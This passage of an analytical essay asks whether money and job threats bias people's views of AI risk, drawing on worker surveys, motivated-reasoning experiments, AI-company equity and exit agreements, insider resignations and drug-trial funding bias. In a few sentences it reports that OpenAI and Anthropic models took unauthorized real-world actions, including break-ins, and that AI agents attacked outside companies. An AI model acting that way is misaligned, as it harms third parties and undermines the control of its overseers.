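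*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that both scores describe technical potential, and neither distinguishes a tool that makes a worker more valuable from one that makes the worker unnecessary. It also linked higher exposure to lower scores for dull, dirty and dangerous working conditions. Exposed workers therefore tend to have more comfortable jobs, and any difference in their opinions about AI could come from that, or from their income or education. Gender could also explain a difference, because women see AI as riskier than men do, according to PsyPost's *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*, and men and women tend to work in different occupations.

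How threatened workers feel is the easiest of the three to measure, but the result depends on how the question is worded. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, September 2026) reported that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. In the four countries Jacobs studied, 37% of workers thought AI was at least "somewhat likely" to replace their job within ten years.

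### Why exposed workers often feel safe

Workers' sense of threat follows their jobs' exposure scores only loosely, though it would follow them closely if workers knew their exposure and cared about it. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, studied workers in Spain before chatbots were common. Workers' concern matched scores based on their tasks more closely than older scores based on how routine their jobs are. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed about 4,300 American workers, who on average put their chance of losing their job to automation at 35%. Food preparation and transport workers put it at nearly one half, and people in education and social services at less than a quarter. This pattern would make sense if workers pictured automation as robots and driverless trucks, but language models are better at the paperwork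 and lesson plans done by the group that felt safer.

More recent survey answers fit the exposure scores better. Jacobs found that 40% of white-collar workers thought AI might replace their job, compared with 29% of manual and service workers, and he notes that researchers expect automation in the same occupations. But he pooled four countries, and the Indian sample was 84% white-collar and more worried about automation than the others, so some of the 11-point gap may be a difference between countries. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs also works, supported the survey. It is hard to say how this conflict of interest would bias the results, because an AI company could like or dislike a finding that office workers fear for their jobs.

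Exposed workers may also feel safe because they expect AI to help them. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2023, 32% of American workers in information and technology thought AI would help them personally more than hurt them, and only 11% thought the reverse. Their optimism may have been accurate or wishful.

### Does a threat to one's job make AI seem more dangerous?

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia provide unusually direct evidence in *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024). In July 2023 they gave 1,041 working-age British adults three office tasks: improving a badly written email, assessing two arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged about half of the participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Afterwards everyone answered questions about their job and about AI.

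Among those who worked without ChatGPT, 57% of people outside professional and managerial jobs agreed that AI "poses a serious threat to humanity", compared with 43% of professionals and managers. Language models can do more of the professionals' and managers' work, so if that exposure alone made people exaggerate the danger, they should have agreed more often than the others. Education doesn't explain much of the gap, since graduates and non-graduates gave similar answers, although income might. However, the two groups felt about equally threatened, with about 20% of professionals and managers and 18% of the others thinking it likely that AI or other technology would replace them within five years. The comparison is therefore good evidence about the effect of exposure but provides little evidence about people who know they have something to lose.

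The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs. It had no detectable effect on that fear, but it made people more positive about AI:

| Statement | Without ChatGPT | Change after using ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Technology will probably replace me within five years | 19% | −3 points (could be chance) |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 49% | −10 points |
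| Government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | −8 points |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | +9 points |

Editing emails for half an hour provides little evidence about catastrophic risk, so the 10-point drop suggests that many people's views on it reflect a general feeling about AI, which a pleasant experience can improve. A bad experience, such as losing clients to a chatbot, might just as easily worsen that feeling, though the experiment didn't test this. Everyone in the sample already had a ChatGPT account, which was still unusual in 2023. The researchers warn in *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (University of St.Gallen, 2025) that workers may feel less secure as companies adopt more powerful systems.

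Jacobs also found that people's fears for their own jobs and for society can differ. People who valued their work mainly for status were very worried about their own jobs but less worried about what AI would do to society. Those who worked mainly for the money were the most pessimistic about society. If people simply projected their own troubles onto the world, each group's worry about society would match its worry about its own jobs.

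### Policy views, and Zhang's experiments

Workers can judge the facts honestly and still want policies that protect them, so their support for regulation is weaker evidence of bias than their factual judgments are. Even so, only some of their policy preferences seem to reflect self-interest. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, workers who were concerned about technology were more likely to want government to slow it down, but hardly more likely to want compensation for those who lose out. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based on 6,056 Americans and Canadians, similarly found that people who believed AI replaces workers' skills were more likely to favor delaying job losses over helping workers adapt. Opinions were already split by party, so some respondents may have been following their politics.

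Experiments can separate the effect of the threat from the effect of a person's politics. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist, ran three in which she told Americans about automation's risk to jobs. Haslberger and colleagues note that her participants changed their factual beliefs about the risk, whether they read about jobs in general or their own. But their policy preferences barely changed. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), people who learned that automation was a much bigger threat to jobs than immigration or trade still opposed immigration and trade, and their support for retraining programs did not increase.

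Menon and Zhang ran another experiment in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace software engineers, teachers and nurses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, respectively, and a control group read no forecast. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast clearly raised worry about losing a job, possibly because people found it more believable. None of the forecasts had much effect on support for retraining or a universal basic income.

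These results fit Sears and Funk's conclusion that material interests usually predict political attitudes weakly. But reading a paragraph about automation is much less threatening than losing a job, and retraining is not what worried workers most want. A similar experiment in Spain by Gallego and colleagues increased support for slowing technology down but not for compensation. Golin and Rauh report that fear of automation changes workers' policy preferences, which conflicts with Zhang's finding. Together, these studies suggest that feeling threatened can increase support for protection from AI, but that a researcher's warning usually isn't threatening enough to do so.

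Workers who want such protection also need other people's support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. A union that wanted to slow AI down to protect its members would do better to talk about jobs than about extinction.

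### Translators, programmers and radiologists

Surveys of single occupations come closer to reaching people with a clear stake. In January 2024, the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members and received 787 responses. Among those who replied, 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. These shares are probably too high for the professions as a whole, because members who had lost work had more reason to reply and the union campaigns for compensation. Still, respondents were reporting experiences rather than predictions, and a translator can often tell when a client has switched to paying for corrections to machine translations.

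Programmers' jobs are among the most exposed to AI, but in the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 64% said AI was no threat to their job, down from 68% a year earlier. More distrusted the accuracy of AI tools (46%) than trusted it (33%). Wanting to feel secure could lead programmers to find fault with the tools, but those who spend their days fixing the tools' mistakes would give the same answers without that motive.

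Merel Huisman and colleagues surveyed 1,041 radiologists and trainees in 54 countries for a 2021 study in *European Radiology*, and 38% feared that AI would replace them. Fear was more common among those with only basic knowledge of AI than among those who knew more. Learning about AI may have reassured doctors, or those who already felt safe may have been more likely to learn about it.

### The German study tested attitudes, not money

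Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, studied whether people misread unwelcome evidence about AI. In one of their experiments, 1,692 German adults saw a table of how many applicants at two offices were satisfied with the handling of their parking permits. The first office had 348 satisfied and 98 dissatisfied applicants, and the second had 202 and 41. The second did better, with 83% satisfied compared with 78%, but anyone who compares only the numbers of satisfied applicants will pick the first.

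When the table labeled the offices "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", people's attitudes to AI made no difference to their answers. Other participants saw the same numbers with the labels "specialized clerks" and "artificial intelligence". Compared with people who saw neutral labels, they were about 20 percentage points more likely to find the right answer if it suited their attitude to AI, and more than 20 points less likely if it strongly contradicted their attitude. The researchers found a similar pattern among another 2,464 people when the table concerned the safety of self-driving cars. When it concerned predictions of which prisoners would reoffend, people were still less likely to find the right answer if it was unwelcome, but no more likely if it was welcome.

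The researchers tested two possible motives, which were a general liking or dislike of AI and a preference for stricter regulation. The preference for regulation had a clear effect only on the predictions about prisoners. Neither motive is a financial stake, because people can dislike AI or want strict rules for it without gaining anything if it fails. Some of the effect may also come from prior beliefs about AI. Only 52% of people got the parking question right, barely better than guessing, so many may have relied on those beliefs instead of doing the arithmetic.

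The study would matter for threatened workers if losing income to AI made them dislike it, because that dislike could distort how they read the evidence. Hemesath and Tepe's results support the idea that dislike distorts how people read evidence, but not that losing income causes the dislike. Repeating the parking experiment with municipal clerks would test both, because the table describes a machine doing their job.

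### The belief that one's own job is safe

Threatened workers may also be biased towards thinking their own jobs are safe. In a Pew survey from December 2022, 62% of Americans expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found a similar gap in the United States and Germany. Most people saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while a quarter were concerned about their own prospects.

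These answers don't prove that anyone is wrong. AI could have a major impact on employment by eliminating a quarter of all jobs, and three quarters of workers would still be right to expect to keep theirs. A better survey would ask workers how likely they are to lose their own job to AI and what share of all workers will lose theirs. In a representative sample, the two answers should have the same average. If workers on average gave 20% for themselves and 40% for all workers, they would be too optimistic about themselves or too pessimistic about others.

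AI researchers are a good test case because they know as much about the technology as anyone. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts has run several times since 2016, includes a question about when machines could do the job of "AI researcher" better and more cheaply than people. In the 2016 round, which Katja Grace and colleagues describe in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), some respondents named the number of years until the chance reached 50%, and others gave the chance at fixed dates. The median answers were:

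| Occupation | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 (2026) | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 10 (2026) | about 90% |
| Surgeon | 30 (2046) | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 (2066) | 10% |

AI researchers thus expected their own job to outlast the other three by decades. They gave it a median 1% chance of becoming automatable within 20 years, by 2036.

Ten years later, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts at choosing experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. But AI is still weaker than people at some parts of the job. When *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety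 proposals, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. AI has not fully automated the occupation, so the 2016 forecasts could still prove right. But a 1% chance of full automation by 2036 now looks far too low, while people still drive most trucks and staff most shops.

We would expect this pattern from people who think their own work is special, but money is probably not the reason. Most of the respondents would have retired by 2066, and some stood to profit from automating research. Like many experts at the time, they may have underestimated how hard physical work is for machines. They also knew the difficult parts of their own job in detail, and surgeons might have predicted that automating surgery would take just as long. The wording of the question also mattered. In the 2023 round, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming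 people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. AI research is both a task and an occupation, so these answers are hard to reconcile whether or not researchers think their own work is special.

Asking surgeons and AI researchers about each other's jobs as well as their own would distinguish between some of these explanations. Suppose both groups expected their own job to be automated in 50 years and the other group's in 30. Neither general caution nor a mistake about physical work could explain that pattern, but inside knowledge of their own jobs still could.

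The question about AI researchers was also the most skipped in the 2023 round, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. But 90% of those who saw it answered it, compared with 96% for the average question, so reluctance to think about it was not widespread.

### Do threatened workers know something others don't?

If threatened workers do judge AI more harshly, they may be better informed rather than biased. A translator sees the mistakes a machine makes with a legal contract, and which clients no longer care about them. Radiologists have a strong case for trusting their own judgment over an outsider's. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five to ten years. Hospitals still employ them, and many cannot find enough.

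However, knowing a job well doesn't guarantee good judgment about AI's effect on it. In early 2025, the AI evaluation organization METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 real tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools for each one. The programmers estimated afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with the tools. Today's tools are much better, but the study still shows that experts can misjudge a tool they have just used on their own work. The programmers also overrated AI, whereas threatened workers with a motive to belittle it would be expected to underrate it.

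Arntz and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group scientific information about the likely effects of automation on jobs, and the group's concern fell. This is some evidence that the worry did not rest on an accurate view of the research, since the information should otherwise have made little difference. But the first version of the paper dates from 2022, and AI has improved quickly since then, so a worker who distrusted the reassurance may have been right.

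Workers' experience on the job helps them judge how well AI does their work and, to a lesser extent, how employers use it. It gives them almost no information about whether AI could escape human control. If displaced translators rated human extinction as more likely than other people did, their job knowledge would be a poor explanation, and it would become more plausible that their economic stake, or anger about their loss, had affected their judgment.

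No published survey seems to have tested whether workers whose jobs AI threatens judge its risks differently. Studies of displaced workers ask about jobs and trust in employers, while studies that ask about catastrophic risk rarely record whether respondents have lost work to AI. General surveys also reach too few displaced workers to answer the question. They made up 3% of the 1,250 people in Dixon's sample, or about 38 people, so a percentage for that group would have a margin of error of about 16 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take almost 400 displaced workers, which at the same rate would mean surveying about 13,000 employed people. That survey would still leave out anyone who was looking for a job.

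## Do people at AI companies play the danger down, or up?

AI company employees are easier to find than translators who have lost work, and their stake is easier to measure. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees held shares reportedly worth $232 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That averages about $44 million each, but most employees have much less. The seven cofounders' shares were worth about $140 billion at the offer price. If the $232 billion includes those shares, everyone else averages about $17 million.

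### How employees come to own shares

A new employee usually receives a grant of shares or of the right to buy them at a fixed price. The grant vests in installments, often over several years. Someone who leaves keeps what has vested and loses the rest.

Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, so AI companies arrange sales in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. About 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the other 525 averaged about $8.3 million. Only people who had held their shares for two years could take part. 李's *IPO前再套现* reports that another sale, of about $7 billion in 2026, was also open to former employees and valued OpenAI at $852 billion. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in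 June 2026, but it will not list this year.

Anthropic raised about $91.6 billion by listing its shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). A lockup stops most holders from selling for up to 180 days and the cofounders for up to 365, so many employees must wait until spring 2027 to sell most of their shares (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Meanwhile, the share price has moved, closing at $97.17 on the first day and $87.64 two trading days later, which cost an employee with 100,000 shares about $950,000 on paper.

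If money influences what employees say, its influence should be strongest in the months before they can sell their shares. For most of Anthropic's staff, that means early 2027 more than the weeks before the listing. However, one engineer's opinion hardly moves the share price of a company worth over a trillion dollars. An ordinary employee therefore has little to gain from misreporting their beliefs, though a chief executive has more. Motivated reasoning can affect even engineers who can't move the price, because they can still want the product to be safe.

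### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees a direct financial reason to keep quiet. In May of that year, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked them to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity. Documents Piper published later showed that OpenAI could also exclude former employees from share sales, which would leave them unable to sell their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing employee, refused to sign the agreement.

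Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's equity. Piper found his signature on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, released most of them from the promise and dropped it from its standard exit papers. In July 2024, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had included similar promises and said it would not enforce them. California has since passed a law, SB 53, that protects employees responsible for assessing catastrophic risks when they report a danger to managers or the authorities, but not when they post about it on social media.

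Because of these agreements, if someone left OpenAI before May 2024 and said nothing, or only kind things, about the company, readers can conclude very little about what that person thought of AI risk. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Even then, all four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. By September 2026, Anthropic employees were discussing human extinction on X under their own names. Insiders' statements are probably better evidence of their beliefs than they were two years ago, although Anthropic may tolerate such discussion more than other companies do.

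### Reasons to play the danger down

Regulation and delay can cost AI companies a lot of money. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. The company argued that such rules belonged at the federal level. More than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other AI companies signed a letter urging the governor to approve the bill, which he vetoed. OpenAI's position matched its financial interest, but many of the people who signed the letter supported the bill even though they held equity.

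Companies may also describe the danger differently to investors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries about extinction himself, examined Anthropic's share prospectus in detail in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He found only brief mentions of existential risk, and thinks that Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible while "downplaying the danger quite a lot". If he is right, Anthropic stressed the danger to the public in September and played it down for investors in October. Strategic misreporting would produce that pattern. So might lawyers using standard prospectus language, but investors can sue over omitted risks, which gives lawyers a reason to list more of them.

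Employees may also grow optimistic about the danger so that they can do their work and still think well of themselves, as the investors did in Bosch-Rosa and colleagues' Berlin experiment. But the OpenAI employee who commented on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* guessed that the "vast majority" of people at OpenAI do not take the risk of extinction seriously, and that most probably don't take the prospect of human-level AI seriously either. The employee compared them to Amazon staff, who mostly have no strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. People who never think about a danger don't need to persuade themselves that it is small, although some may avoid the subject because it is unpleasant.

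Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, drew a similar contrast. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Both companies give their staff equity, so equity alone can't explain why the two staffs think differently. Differences in whom they hire probably explain more.

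Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This was his impression, not a survey result. Senior employees usually have more equity, so if equity made people complacent, we might expect them to be less concerned. But they may also know more about the newest models, and many joined when their companies were small and attracted people who already worried about AI. Money may matter less to them too, and the OpenAI employee thinks quite a few senior people at OpenAI no longer work for financial gain.

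Anthropic has tried to keep some decisions away from people with equity. Its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), describes a trust that elects most of the company's board and whose trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested". The trust's shares carry no right to profits. But by Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees, who own a great deal of equity, can together overrule the trust.

### How sincere staff can make up a reckless company

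A company could behave recklessly even if nobody in it had a biased view of the danger. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* illustrates this with a company that has two options. It can race ahead, with a 10% chance of destroying the world and no benefit otherwise, or slow down and certainly lose 20% of its market share. If the company's value is proportional to its market share, the expected losses to its owners are:

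- racing ahead: 10% × 100% of the company's value = 10%
- slowing down: 20%

A company that cared only about money would race ahead, because its owners can lose only the money they invested, whether the company goes bankrupt or AI causes human extinction.

An AI company's employees would presumably rather stay alive. The company can get around this by hiring only people who honestly think the risk is small, or by replacing anyone who objects. Suppose 1,000 employees would each give up $1 million to get rid of a 10% risk of dying. If all of them refuse to work, the project stops and they all get what they want. If only one refuses, the company hires someone else, the risk falls to perhaps 9.99%, and the person who refused has lost $1 million for almost nothing. So each of them keeps working, and the company carries on as before, even though an anonymous survey would show that they were all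 worried.

The OpenAI employee doubts that firings matter much, because OpenAI rarely fires people for worrying about extinction. More often, people with those worries feel sidelined and leave. Safety projects do much better there if they also improve the models or prevent an embarrassing failure in a current product. This pressure is gentler than the threat of being fired, but it could still make the remaining staff less worried on average without changing anyone's mind.

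Competing companies face the same problem as the 1,000 employees. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter signed by Amodei and many other insiders, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. David Sacks does not accept this excuse. He asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). His question has force, because "someone else would do it anyway" is a convenient belief for anyone who wants to carry on. But a company that stopped alone could lose its business and leave the danger almost unchanged, so carrying on does not prove that a company's warnings are insincere.

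A more informative test would be what companies give up when their rivals don't have to do the same. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training after their models took unauthorized actions in the real world. But OpenAI also told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best released model. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

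### Reasons to play the danger up

On September 12, 2026, days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for AI development to slow down. Altman urged caution the same day, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also supported Amodei's position.

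The Associated Press report carried by ABC News said that Anthropic and OpenAI might gain public favor and a reputation as cautious market leaders from warning about AI's dangers, besides new capital and a role in writing the rules. A frightening model may also sound useful to businesses, since software capable enough to threaten humanity could presumably do routine work such as accounting.

Anthropic's spokesperson replied that it had called for regulation for several years. This suggests that Anthropic did not adopt the position for its listing, but it was also raising money from investors during those years. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The pause is better evidence of sincerity because delays are expensive, although OpenAI also had to investigate break-ins by its own models.

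Sacks's main charge is *regulatory capture*, where companies get rules that serve their own interests instead of the public's. In October 2025, he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In July 2026, while defending open-source models, which anyone can download and build on, he said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) makes the related argument that Anthropic cannot afford to lose its place in an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating.

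Safety rules could protect large AI companies from smaller competitors because some of the costs of compliance are the same for everyone. A law that made every AI developer spend $50 million a year on testing would cost Anthropic less than 0.1% of its annual revenue, at the rate of the $16.8 billion it took in during the third quarter of 2026. The same law would cost a startup with $100 million in revenue half of it. Amodei answered in October 2025 that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which exempts companies with revenue under $500 million from its main requirements, and that startups are among its most important customers. This is a good answer for SB 53, but it wouldn't apply to restrictions on Chinese open-source models, which could remove some of Anthropic's competitors whatever their revenue.

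In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to deny that AI needs regulation, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A reader can likewise take a company's warning seriously while distrusting the law it proposes.

The timing of the warnings fits the theory that companies talk up the danger before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing in June, employees published their letter in July, Amodei called for a slowdown in September and trading began in November. But AI agents attacked outside companies in those same months, which alarmed people who own no shares as well. Employees of Google and Meta, which have been publicly traded for years, also signed the letter. And if Anthropic meant its warnings to attract investors, it is especially odd that it gave extinction so little space in the prospectus it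 wrote for them.

Altman's decision not to list OpenAI in 2026 also has two plausible explanations, safety and a higher valuation. He called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" and cited the safety work ahead (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). He also denied that the markets were the reason (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). But *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had reported in June that OpenAI might wait until 2027 in the hope of a higher valuation. Altman may have had both reasons. Because the delay may have suited OpenAI's finances anyway, it is weak evidence that he was willing to give up money for safety.

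### Insiders who spoke at their own expense

People who lose money by speaking out are easier to believe, but they vary a great deal in how much they lost and what stake they still had.

| Who spoke | What it cost them | Stake they still had |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, left Google in 2023 | Future pay, at the age of 75 | Wealth from a decade at Google |
| Jan Leike, left OpenAI in 2024 | Any equity that had not vested | A new job at Anthropic, a rival |
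| Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 | About $2 million, as he then expected | Uncertain until OpenAI dropped its threat |
| Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic in 2026 | All of his Anthropic equity | OpenAI equity |
| Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, still at Anthropic in September 2026 | Nothing known | Their jobs at Anthropic |

Coxon could have kept some of his Anthropic shares by waiting two months to leave. He gave up those shares, whose value nobody has published, to leave and speak out immediately, so it is hard to believe that he privately thought AI was safe. We can't tell from his choice how dangerous he thinks AI is, since someone could have made it whether they put the chance of extinction at 2% or 60%.

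Coxon still has a stake in the industry through his OpenAI equity. His shares could rise if warnings make AI companies look powerful, but they would probably fall if the warnings lead to the pause he wants. He also wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, which makes it unlikely that he was trying to promote OpenAI.

Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their equity had vested. Their resignations cost them future pay but not what they had already earned, so they are weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's. They are some evidence, though, because a former employee who still owns shares loses money if the public takes the warning seriously and the share price falls.

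Leike's case is harder to interpret. When he left OpenAI, he wrote that safety had taken second place to new products, and within weeks he joined Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI partly on its reputation for safety. His criticism may have served Anthropic's interests, but it may also reflect why he chose to work there.

Hubinger gave up nothing that we know of, but he was the most specific. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was not clearly on track to find a way to align superintelligence. It is hard to see how the second remark would help to sell shares, though a company might like its staff to call its product powerful.

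Losing money doesn't make any of these people more likely to be right about AI. People have given up careers and savings for predictions that failed, and a public sacrifice can make a belief harder to abandon. If AI turns out to be less dangerous than Coxon fears, he will have to admit that he gave up his shares for a mistake. Insiders' warnings deserve attention mainly for the evidence behind them, and outsiders can examine some of that evidence, including the break-ins. The number of resignations is a poor measure of opinion inside the companies, because an employee who thinks AI is safe and leaves for a better job doesn't make the news.

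### A letter that cost little to sign

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signers when it appeared on July 28, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and more than 1,300 by September, according to Nolan. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down now. Amodei and several other Anthropic cofounders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

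Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so their employees took little risk by signing it. OpenAI employees who supported SB 1047 two years earlier contradicted their employer in public, which is better evidence that they meant what they said. The signers of the letter might also gain or lose money if they got what they asked for, because a slower pace could delay profits but could also protect the companies in the lead.

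The letter still rules out the crudest theory about equity, that owning it prevents insiders from admitting danger. Some of the signers own billions of dollars in shares, and they all signed a statement that AI might develop beyond anyone's ability to control it. But the letter is poor evidence of what a typical employee thinks. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, and Google and Meta have many more, so most people at these companies did not sign. They may be unworried, they may dislike the idea of government involvement, or they may never have seen the letter. Surveys in which researchers choose whom to ask can measure typical opinion better than a petition that people volunteer to sign.

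The signers may also have had a good reason to begin with something easy. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. It would help the 1,000 employees in the earlier example, because someone who would never be the only one to refuse to work might refuse after seeing that hundreds of colleagues felt the same.

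### Shares pledged to charity

Many Anthropic employees plan to give away part of their equity, which makes their stake less selfish but does not remove it. According to Canelakes, about half of the staff have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares through the company's donation program. Anthropic matches pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees. The seven cofounders have promised 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The prospectus calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Even if they keep them, they will have about $28 billion left, or $4 billion each on average.

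A pledge can even increase how much depends on the share price. Take a longer-serving employee with 100,000 shares who has pledged half of them. If the price falls by $10, the loss is

- to the employee: 50,000 × $10 = $500,000
- to charity: 50,000 × 4 × $10 = $2 million

Without the pledge, the employee would have lost $1 million and the charity would have lost nothing. With it, an employee who cares a lot about the charity may want the company to succeed even more, and can feel good about wanting it. That could make the employee more optimistic about AI, as self-image did for the Berlin investors, but nobody has tested this. Either way, giving money away doesn't show that an employee's risk judgments are disinterested.

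The end of Anthropic's lockup could provide better evidence than pledges or resignations. Thousands of employees will become able to sell their shares at about the same time, on a schedule that doesn't depend on their views about AI. Researchers could survey them anonymously about the danger before and after, and ask OpenAI's staff the same questions if OpenAI has not gone public by then. If Anthropic's employees changed their answers and OpenAI's did not, being able to sell shares would be a likely reason. In *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo raised the possibility that many will quit. The researchers would need to keep surveying those who did, because if the most worried employees left first, the remaining staff would seem less worried even if nobody had changed their mind.

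## Does the source of research funding shape conclusions about AI risk?

Some of the shares that Anthropic's employees have pledged to charity will probably fund AI safety research. Researchers who receive that money may never own AI stock, but their salaries depend on what donors consider worth studying. The best evidence on whether such dependence affects conclusions comes from medicine, where companies and public bodies often fund similar studies, so reviewers can compare the results.

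### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. It reports risk ratios, where 1.27 means that something happened 1.27 times as often in the company-sponsored studies as in the others.

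| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favor the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favor the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favor the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If half of the independent studies of a drug found that it worked, the first ratio implies that about 64% of the sponsored studies would. The estimate for harms rests on only four papers, so it is too uncertain to use. Conclusions agreed with results less often in the sponsored studies, so some of the effect seems to come from how people write up a study.

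Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called it "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). But the Cochrane review grades the evidence more cautiously, as moderate quality on effectiveness and low quality on conclusions.

A sponsor can influence a study by choosing the question, designing and running the trial, analyzing the data, reporting only the favorable results, or wording the conclusions generously. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo 2021) gives examples of several of these. Companies choose which treatment to compare theirs with, at what dose and for how long. Journals have published far more of the favorable antidepressant trials than the unfavorable ones, and have published some favorable results more than once. All of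 this can happen in carefully conducted studies. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard measures of quality, and the sponsored ones were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment).

Newer trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. Results favored the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Companies may have been more willing to fund trials alone when they were surest of the product, in which case part of the difference reflects good information rather than bias.

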